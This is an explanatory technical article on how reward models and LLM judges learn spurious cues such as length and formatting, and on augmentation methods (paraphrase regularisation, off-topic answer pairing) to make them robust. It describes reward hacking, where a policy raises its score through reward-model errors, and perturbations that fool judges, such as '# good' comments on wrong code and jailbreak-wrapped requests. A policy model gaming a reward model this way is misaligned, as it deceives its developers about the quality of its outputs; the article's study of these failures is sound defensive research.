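# Data augmentation for robust reward models and judges: methods and evidence

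## How reward models and judges are trained, and what they learn by mistake

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a numerical score. Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. This training is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chat systems such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the language model, called the policy, to raise the predicted score. A judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and writes a verdict on them.

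Reward models and many judges learn from labelled examples, which contain accidental correlations between the labels and features other than quality. For example, people who compare answers often choose the longer one, or the one with bullet points, so a model can learn to score length or bullet points instead of quality. Data augmentation is one family of remedies. The developer constructs extra training examples in which such features no longer predict the label.

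### Four kinds of model

Training a scalar reward model starts from preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The developer takes an existing language model, removes the layer that predicts the next token, and puts in its place a linear layer with a single output, the reward $r(x,y)$. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe this as a common construction. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two rewards into the probability that a person would choose the first answer:

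$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If both answers get the same reward, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Both values depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

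A pairwise preference model takes both answers as input together. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) puts the prompt, "response A" and "response B" into one input and trains the model to output the letter of the better answer. The probability of "A" estimates $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. This format is more flexible than Bradley–Terry, which it contains as a special case, because preferences don't have to follow from one number per answer, but ranking many answers takes many comparisons.

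A generative judge gives its verdict as text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried three set-ups in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*: comparing two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading with a reference solution in the prompt. GPT-4 as judge agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers can prompt a model to judge without further training, or fine-tune it on written judgments. If a pipeline needs a numerical score, it can use the judge's token probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning about a maths answer and then derives the score from the probabilities of keywords such as "Yes" and "No".

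Different judging formats can produce conflicting results, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges*. For example, a judge may grade answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 but still pick B in a direct comparison.

A verifier has a narrower job. It maps a question, a reference answer and a response to yes or no: does the response agree with the reference? (Some authors use "verifier" for any reward model.) If $p$ is the model's probability of "yes" and $\hat y$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

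$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y \log p + (1-\hat y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Giving a judge a reference answer prevents many grading errors, but not all. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step reduced these failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3. This is thin evidence for any exact rate, since it comes from only 20 trials with a 2023 model.

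### How a spurious cue gets into the score

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without making an answer better. In the standard example, from Liu, Xiong and colleagues, if the chosen answer is longer in 80% of training pairs, a model that only counts tokens is right on 80% of them.

The Bradley–Terry loss allows this. A model that ignores content and scores every longer answer 1.39 higher (the logarithm of 4) reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The loss penalizes the 20% of pairs the rule gets wrong, but it does not depend on why a prediction was right. If length and quality rose together perfectly, the training data could not separate them, because weight could move from one to the other without changing any prediction. Liu, Xiong and colleagues add two practical obstacles. Both answers in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a model can do well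 by comparing the answers and barely using the prompt. There is also no full list of the cues, so nobody can correct for each by hand.

Real preference data is less skewed than 80%, but even the milder skew is a concern. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length effects on WebGPT (questions answered from the web, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic labels). They then trained policies against the resulting reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

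| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

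In WebGPT, the longer response is the preferred one 56% of the time, yet the trained model's rewards correlate with length at 0.72, probably because length is easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the rewards for the two responses in each training pair over several epochs. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little about them. Where the gap was large, the model favored the longer response, including on the pairs it got confidently wrong.

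Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected if the evaluation pairs still favour longer answers, but these poor results are a good reason to try adding data instead.

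Length is the best-studied cue, but not the only one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference collection. When only one answer used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The team then wrote test pairs that differed mainly in one of five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness) and compared human choices with those of a reward model trained on the collection. On average, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with the model's.

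Judges can have the same fault. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief one, and some prompts ask for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore acknowledges that zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models heavily favoured list-formatted answers, but their preferences differed from people's less on structure than on any other feature tested, because people liked the lists too.

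### Why a small error matters once something optimises the score

Best-of-N means drawing N answers from a policy and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. A small flaw can make a decent reward model a bad selector. In a hypothetical case, 5 of every 100 answers open with a confident sentence and then get the facts wrong. The reward model scores these above all other answers and ranks the rest perfectly. On random pairs, it errs only when exactly one of the two answers is confident and wrong. This happens in 9.5% of pairs, so its test accuracy is 90.5%.

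Best-of-N returns one of the bad answers whenever at least one is among the N samples, which happens with probability $1-0.95^N$. This probability is 5% for a single sample, 19% for N = 4, 56% for N = 16 and 96% for N = 64. It rises even though the reward model stays the same, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer that the model wrongly scores highly.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward through errors in the reward model rather than through better answers. Reinforcement learning can produce it, as best-of-N can, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model, training a second "proxy" model on the gold model's labels, and optimising answers against the proxy. Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning,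 too much optimisation eventually lowered the gold score.

Adding more comparisons of the same kind seems to help only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gain in gold reward follows $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and ranges from 600 to 300,000. Across that 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by about 40%.

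The last two rows of the table from Singhal and colleagues show the same process with a real cue, length. PPO more than doubled answer length on WebGPT, and only 2% of the reward gain came from anything other than length. In a further test, they discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. This policy won 56% of simulated comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Singhal and colleagues say the simulated raters may favour length. But length alone does not explain the wins, because keeping the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

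### Invariance and sensitivity

Augmentation aims to make scores invariant to spurious cues and sensitive to quality. Invariance means that $r(x,y) = r(x,y')$ when $y$ and $y'$ are equally good and differ only in a spurious cue such as formatting. Sensitivity means that $r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)$ when $y^+$ is better than $y^-$, even if the two look alike.

A developer needs both invariance and sensitivity, because a model that gives every answer the same score is perfectly invariant but useless, and a model that scores answers by token count will pass a sensitivity test in which the better answers happen to be longer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity with subtle changes of content and invariance with changes of style.

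Added pairs can make a reward model invariant to length. Suppose the longer answer wins in 80 of 100 pairs. If developers add 60 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the longer answer wins in 80 of 160, and scoring by length alone no longer lowers the loss. If they add 200 such pairs instead, length becomes predictive again, but now in favor of shorter answers. Developers can also pair two equally good answers of different length and label them a tie, which requires a small extension of the loss. To make the model sensitive to factual errors, they can insert one into a good answer, keep the length and format fixed, and label the damaged copy as rejected.

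Many of these methods use counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer meant to differ in a single chosen feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on text classifiers, where a developer might edit a positive film review just enough to make it negative, and on gender bias in language models. They also note that untargeted edits sometimes did little because they lacked variety.

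### What RewardBench measures

Papers on reward models usually report a score on RewardBench, a benchmark Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. A model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Category | Pairs | What the model must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer from a weaker one, on open-ended requests |
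| Chat Hard | 456 | Subtly different answers, many of them polished replies to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals from harmful text; useful replies from needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and maths from flawed versions |

Chat Hard comes closest to a test for spurious cues, since many of its rejected answers look good on the surface. It also had the most room for improvement in 2024, when the leading model scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. The categories are small enough for noise to matter. A model with a true accuracy of 65% on Chat Hard has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a one-point gain there is weak evidence of improvement by itself.

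Overall scores also need care because papers calculate them differently. The original average included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, while later papers, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), report only the four categories and their average. Dropping the fifth section raises the 2024 leader's overall score from 89.0 to 90.8.

A reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee that it will train a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the performance of policies trained with those models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench, uses mostly unseen human prompts. Except in one section on ties, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the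 original. Its scores correlate well with best-of-N results but are less reliable for predicting reinforcement learning results, which can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models.

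## Testing with reworded inputs and training for consistent scores

Before adding training data, a developer needs to know which changes to an input move the score when they shouldn't. One way to find out is to take labelled pairs, edit the text without changing which answer is better, and score the pairs again. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 automatic edits to RewardBench and tested ten of the benchmark's highest-scoring models. Seven were scalar reward models and three were generative judges.

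### Edits that should not change the winner

Few edits leave an answer's quality exactly the same. Adding quotation marks around an answer, for example, arguably makes it uglier, so a slightly lower score would be fair. But if both answers in a pair get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher. Wu and colleagues therefore compare rankings instead of raw scores, and report how much accuracy drops from the original pairs to the edited ones.

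The edits fall into three families:

- Controlled edits follow fixed templates. They put spaces around punctuation, append an empty phrase such as "and true is true", or copy the chosen answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic edits imitate the noise in real inputs. They include paraphrases written by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typos, and homoglyphs (characters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones).
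- Domain-targeted edits apply to code, maths or safety prompts. In RewardBench's maths pairs, for example, the chosen answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answer always puts it under an "# Answer" header. One edit swaps the two formats.

The results for three of the ten models show how much the damage varies. The first two are scalar reward models and the third is a generative judge.

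| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Chosen answer copied above the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Homoglyphs | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped maths formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
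| "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| A jailbreak prompt around a harmful request | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% | 92% → 89% |

Accuracy below 50% means that the model usually scores the worse answer higher. The code comments pushed two of the three models below 50%. The extra text alone doesn't explain this, because accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten models when both answers carried "# bad" on every line. Swapping the maths formats also lowered the raw scores of chosen answers and raised those of rejected ones, which suggests that the scores had depended on the box as well as the maths.

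If a reward model will only score a policy's outputs, the failures that matter most are those caused by edits the policy could produce itself. A policy in training can easily learn to write "# good" after each line, but it is much less likely to start replacing letters with Cyrillic look-alikes.

Wu and colleagues also found that the scalar model with the best accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so the top model on a leaderboard can be the wrong choice. Some edits barely changed the rankings but moved the raw scores a lot, which could destabilise reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. Even an improvement can be a warning sign, as when QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after an edit that appended empty phrases.

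### Penalising the gap between an answer and its paraphrase

The same paper proposes a remedy. Wu and colleagues started with HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored answers from open-ended conversations, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer. Each training example then has a prompt $x$, an answer $y$, its paraphrase $\tilde y$ and a score $s$. The reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

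The first term is ordinary regression, which pulls the reward towards the given score. The second is a regularisation term, which penalises any difference between the rewards for the answer and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues set its weight, $\alpha$, to 10. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which worked less well in preliminary tests.

For comparison, they trained a second model with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more example with the same score:

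$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2\big]$$

Suppose the given score is 4, and the model scores the answer 3.5 and its paraphrase 3. Plain augmentation produces a loss of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. With $\alpha = 10$, the regularised loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75, over 90% of which comes from the gap between the two rewards. Only the first term keeps the model from giving every answer the same reward, so a large $\alpha$ could make the model more consistent but worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

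The results suggest that some of this happened. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the edited ones.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | Plain augmentation | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

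Wu and colleagues emphasise that regularisation roughly halves the drop on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But just over half of that reduction comes from the regularised model doing 4.2 points worse on the original pairs, and the rest from it doing 3.6 points better on the edited ones. On Safety, it does worse than the standard model both before and after editing. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit code or maths examples either, and performance on Reasoning improved.

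They also argue that accuracy on edited pairs is the better guide to quality, since models may have overfitted to the original benchmark, in which case the lost points may never have reflected real quality. This is plausible for models tuned to score well on a leaderboard, but less convincing for these three, which Wu and colleagues trained themselves with mostly default settings. A developer who expects clean inputs should probably treat the drop of 1.7 to 5.7 points on the original pairs as a real loss of quality.

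More surprisingly, training on paraphrases also helped with other edits. Averaged over all edits except paraphrases, the drop shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3 on Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard. The drop under paraphrase on Chat Hard hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4). So the penalty seems to make scores more stable in general, and the benefit doesn't depend on the model getting better at recognising paraphrases.

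To see whether this produces better outputs, Wu and colleagues ran best-of-64 with each reward model, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the regularised model's picks against the standard model's. They also fine-tuned a policy on each model's picks and compared the policies' answers. The regularised model won up to 59% of comparisons. Longer answers don't explain this, since when the two answers differed by at most 3 tokens, it still won 58% and 57% in the two best-of-64 tests, and 52% after fine-tuning. Those checks used only 100 to 250 comparisons each, so the standard error is 3 to 5 points and the 52% could easily be chance. The judge is also the model that wrote the paraphrases, so any bias towards its own phrasing could have affected both the training data and the evaluation. The study used no human raters to rule this out.

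### An earlier test: similar prompts, different answers

All these tests check invariance, so a model can pass them even if its scores depend little on what the prompt asks for. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, had already tested the opposite property, sensitivity to changes in what the prompt asks for. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

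Shen and colleagues built the examples automatically from four preference datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 (1 means that the embeddings point the same way). They then took the answer people preferred for each prompt. With prompts $I^A$ and $I^B$ and preferred answers $r^A$ and $r^B$, the reward model has to pass two checks:

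- Response consistency: for prompt $I^A$, the model scores $r^A$ above $r^B$.
- Instruction consistency: answer $r^A$ scores higher with prompt $I^A$ than with prompt $I^B$.

Random scoring would pass each check half the time. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B passed the first check 53.6% of the time and the second 49.4%. Three of the paper's authors, voting by majority on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. The models' low score on the second check is less serious than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so nothing in training makes rewards comparable across prompts. This does not explain their low score on the first check.

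Accuracy on the usual test pairs did not reveal the models' inconsistency. The standard models scored 75.6% on those pairs. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, response consistency rose to 64.2%, but accuracy on the usual pairs rose only to 76.6%. They call the consistency gain unfair because the training and test examples share a format.

They also tried a form of augmentation that doesn't use this format. For each preference pair, they used a tool to make five versions of the answers with words replaced by synonyms. They then plotted the versions' embeddings in two dimensions and trained on one from the outer edge of the cloud instead of the original. Combined with a second technique, which averages rewards over similar training examples, this raised the two consistency scores to 57.3% and 54.1%. Leaving out the synonym step lowered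 the scores by 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the synonyms had very little effect.

There is some evidence that a more consistent reward model improves the policy trained with it. On Stack Exchange questions, human raters scored a policy trained with the fine-tuned reward model at 57.8% for usefulness, against 50.9% with the standard one. Factuality barely changed (49.1% to 50.0%). These are small models from 2023, and the near-chance scores are probably a poor guide to current ones.

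### What paraphrase tests can miss

A paraphrase can change the quality of an answer. Wu and colleagues spot-checked their edits by hand and say they can't guarantee equivalence. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". For this type of edit and two others, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the result. But Shen and colleagues looked for similarities of 0.75 to 0.9 to find prompts with *different* meanings. The two teams used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but passing such a filter doesn't guarantee that two texts mean the same thing.

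A bad paraphrase adds noise to a test, but it does more harm in training. If the paraphraser drops a "not" or changes a figure, the regularisation term trains the reward model to give similar scores to a correct answer and an incorrect one.

Rewrites by a language model can also share changes unrelated to the intended one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses controlled rewrites to find where a reward model represents attributes such as length and confidence. It has a separate training term for these shared changes, to distinguish them from the attribute.

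The second limit is that a paraphrase test only covers the variation its generator produces. Wu and colleagues told their generator to keep the style of the original, so their paraphrases reveal little about whether a model rewards style. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can judge if a recorded behaviour fulfils an instruction. It rewords the instruction by changing the words, changing the syntax, or shifting the perspective between the action and the goal. The shift in perspective alone reversed the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout on more than half the recordings, which a test limited to synonyms would not have shown.

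Style is sometimes part of quality. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, takes answers in four styles and pairs each with a prompt written to suit it. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one fits a workshop for teenagers. A reward model trained to ignore style everywhere would do badly on such prompts.

### Mining the labels for surface patterns

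The other diagnostic method searches the preference data for surface patterns that predict the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search, so nobody has to guess the patterns in advance. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each with a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code against the examples and sends faulty lines back for repair. After removing duplicates, the program runs every pattern on all the data and tests whether it occurs with one label more often than expected by chance, correcting for the number of patterns tried. It keeps a pattern only if the result also holds on a held-out 30% of the data.

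Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to RewardBench 2. They report the odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer with the pattern has a given label, divided by the odds for an answer without it. A ratio of 1 means no association between the pattern and the label.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
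| Safety | an apology | chosen | 25.5 |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | section headers | chosen | 2.8 |

In the maths subset, 86% of the answers with the stock opening phrase were the chosen ones, compared with about 21% of the answers without it, as inferred from the odds ratio. A single strong model may have written most of the answers with this phrase, in which case the phrase identifies the model but has no effect on quality. The number of cases may also be small, since the procedure accepts patterns that occur in as few as five examples. In the subset that tests precise instruction following, the procedure kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

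The same feature can predict preference in one dataset and rejection in another. Long answers and bullet points predict rejection in the Focus subset, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators of a common training collection usually chose the answer with a list. A developer should therefore look for these associations in the data that will train the model.

A reward model may not use a pattern that exists in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on RewardBench 2. They did test whether text classifiers rely on such patterns, by having a language model remove the pattern from an example while keeping the correct label, then measuring how far the classifier's prediction moved. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the statistical search found ten patterns. BERT, a small language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and its successor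 RoBERTa relied on six. On film reviews, the search found patterns with average odds ratios of about 5, mostly words like "superb" and "terrible", and BERT relied on none of the 13 that could be tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the label records.

The apologies in the safety subset may be a similar case, because they often come with refusals, and refusing is often the right answer there. Someone still has to decide which patterns are spurious. The search also misses anything that a line of code can't detect, such as a flattering tone.

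*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model instead of the labels. It proposes explanations for the scores that RM-Mistral-7B gave to 50 pairs of answers and keeps those that pass a counterfactual check. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty stated in numbers. The list is unlikely to be complete because the sample is small, but it points to features that the model itself seems to reward, which a search of the labels can't do.

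## Pairing prompts with answers to other prompts

Anyone who looks for spurious cues one at a time will miss some. RRM ("robust reward model") is meant to weaken every cue that lies in the answers alone, including cues nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released it in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. The developer takes an existing preference dataset, gives each prompt some answers written for other prompts, and labels the new pairs by a fixed rule. No language model has to write or rewrite text, so the method avoids the faulty paraphrases that can spoil consistency training.

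### Fifteen pairs from one prompt

Suppose one training example asks how to boil an egg and has a chosen and a rejected answer. The developer shuffles the dataset twice and lines up the shuffled copies with the original, so the egg example now sits beside two random others, say one about tides and one about sorting a list in Python. These contribute four borrowed answers. With the prompt's own two, that makes six answers and 15 possible pairs:

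- In 1 pair, both answers belong to the egg prompt, and the original label stands.
- In 8 pairs, an egg answer meets a borrowed answer, and the egg answer wins.
- In 6 pairs, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

RRM is a pairwise model, which outputs the probability $p$ that the first answer is better. The training target $t$ is 1 if the first answer wins, 0 if the second wins, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss used for verifiers, with $t$ in place of $\hat y$, is smallest when $p=t$, so a tie label penalises any confident preference. A Bradley–Terry model can use the same loss with $p=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, and a tie then pulls the two rewards together. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts RRM to a Bradley–Terry model by penalising the squared difference between the two rewards.

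To see what happens to a cue, take an extreme case in which every chosen answer in the dataset has 300 tokens and every rejected answer has 100. Length then predicts the original labels perfectly. The 15 pairs look like this:

| Pairs | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins | Tie, different lengths | Same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own answer against borrowed answer (8) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
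| Two borrowed answers (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total (15) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the nine pairs whose answers differ in length, the longer answer wins three times, loses twice and ties four times. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate falls from 100% to 56%. The small advantage that remains comes from the original pair.

The same arithmetic works for any feature of an answer, even one nobody has identified. Each shuffle uses every example once, so each answer wins four of the added pairs, loses four and ties six. The win rate of a stock phrase that occurs only in chosen answers falls from 100% to 53%, because each of those answers now has five wins, four losses and six ties.

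Real data is less extreme. In the preference data Liu and colleagues used, the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of pairs. After they added the new pairs and removed the ones an ordinary reward model already got right, the lengths were close to balanced, with chosen answers slightly shorter on average.

### The causal argument

Liu and colleagues derive the construction from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one answer responds to the prompt than the other. The two answers alone determine an artifact $A$, which includes everything about them that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. The preference label $C$ depends on $S$. A good reward model should behave as if there were no arrow from $A$ to $C$, but ordinary preference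 data isn't always enough to determine whether there is one.

If there is no such arrow, two statements of independence hold:

$$A \perp C \mid (Y_1,Y_2), \qquad A \perp C \mid S$$

The left condition means that once the two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are fixed, the artifact carries no further information about the label. A developer can build data that fits this condition by keeping the answers and changing the prompt. One of the two answers about tides wins under the tides prompt, but they tie under the egg prompt, though their length and formatting are the same in both cases. The right condition means that the artifact carries no information about the label once the contextual signal is fixed. To fit this condition, the developer keeps an egg answer as the winner and varies the loser, so that answers of every length and format lose to it.

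From this, Liu and colleagues prove that there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$ if a reward model trains on both the original and the added examples. Their two-sentence proof is that an arrow would break the independence statements, which the added examples satisfy.

This is too quick. The original pairs are still in the training set, and if people rewarded length in those pairs, the dependence is still there. A model can also satisfy all the added labels and keep its bias. With $\ell(y)$ for the number of tokens in an answer, consider the reward

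$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}10+0.01\,\ell(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is on topic for } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the egg prompt, an egg answer beats a borrowed one by more than 10 points, so the model gets all eight of those pairs right. Two borrowed answers tie because both score 0. But a 300-token egg answer scores 2 points higher than a 100-token one, just as it would under a model trained without the added data. A policy mostly writes on-topic answers, so the bias would do its damage there. The causal graph doesn't exclude this reward either, because a preference for length that applies only to on-topic answers depends on the prompt and therefore counts as part of $S$.

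*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, counterfactual invariance: changing only the spurious factor must never change the reward. The reward above fails this test because adding 100 tokens of padding to an on-topic answer raises the answer's score by 1.

The most direct evidence on whether trained networks end up with a reward like this comes from an earlier, simpler version of the method. Singhal and colleagues enlarged the dataset by 25% with pairs in which a prompt's own rejected answer is labeled better than a randomly drawn chosen answer to another prompt. They measured the correlation between reward and length within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, where topic can't explain the differences.

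| Dataset | Correlation with length, standard → with added pairs | Accuracy, standard → with added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → 0.35 | 61.5% → 62.5% |
| Stack | 0.55 → 0.37 | 70% → 72.6% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.43 | 80% → 80% |

The correlation fell by between a third and a half, and unlike length balancing, the method did not reduce accuracy. So off-topic pairs change how a model scores on-topic answers, an effect the counterexample shows is not guaranteed. But they leave much of the length preference in place, even though these pairs tend to favor shorter answers, because the winners are all rejected answers and the losers are all chosen ones. Some of the remaining preference may be legitimate.

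### When the labels are wrong

In four of the eight pairs where a prompt's own answer wins, the winner is the answer that people rejected. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that a rejected answer is usually still acceptable, since a language model normally wrote it for that prompt. That is reasonable when the rejected answer is only a bit less helpful than the chosen one, but not when it is harmful. If a prompt asks for help with a crime and the rejected answer gives it, a borrowed "I can't help with that" is clearly better, yet the rule trains the model to prefer the harmful answer. The tie rule has a similar fault because it treats a safe and an unsafe borrowed answer as equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave the remedies, such as screening the winners with a separate safety model, to future work.

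Lu and colleagues had a related problem with their method, which rewards answers for reflecting the intent of the prompt. Refusals can look off topic compared with answers that comply with a harmful prompt, so the researchers turn off this extra reward signal in extreme cases.

The method also can't balance a cue that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with an opinion the user has stated. A borrowed answer will almost never agree with that opinion, so in the added pairs agreement occurs almost only in winners. The same is true of repeating words from the question, and a model could get most of the eight pairs right by counting the words each answer shares with the question. Liu and colleagues analysed length, and they planted a stock phrase and an emoji. All three can occur in an answer to any prompt, so their tests don't cover this risk. A developer worried about sycophancy should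 use another method to address it.

### Are off-topic pairs too easy?

Reward models can already mostly tell when an answer is about a different topic from the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the added pairs "can be too easy", so they filtered them. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap in each pair during training, the added pairs formed a separate cluster that the model got right with high confidence.

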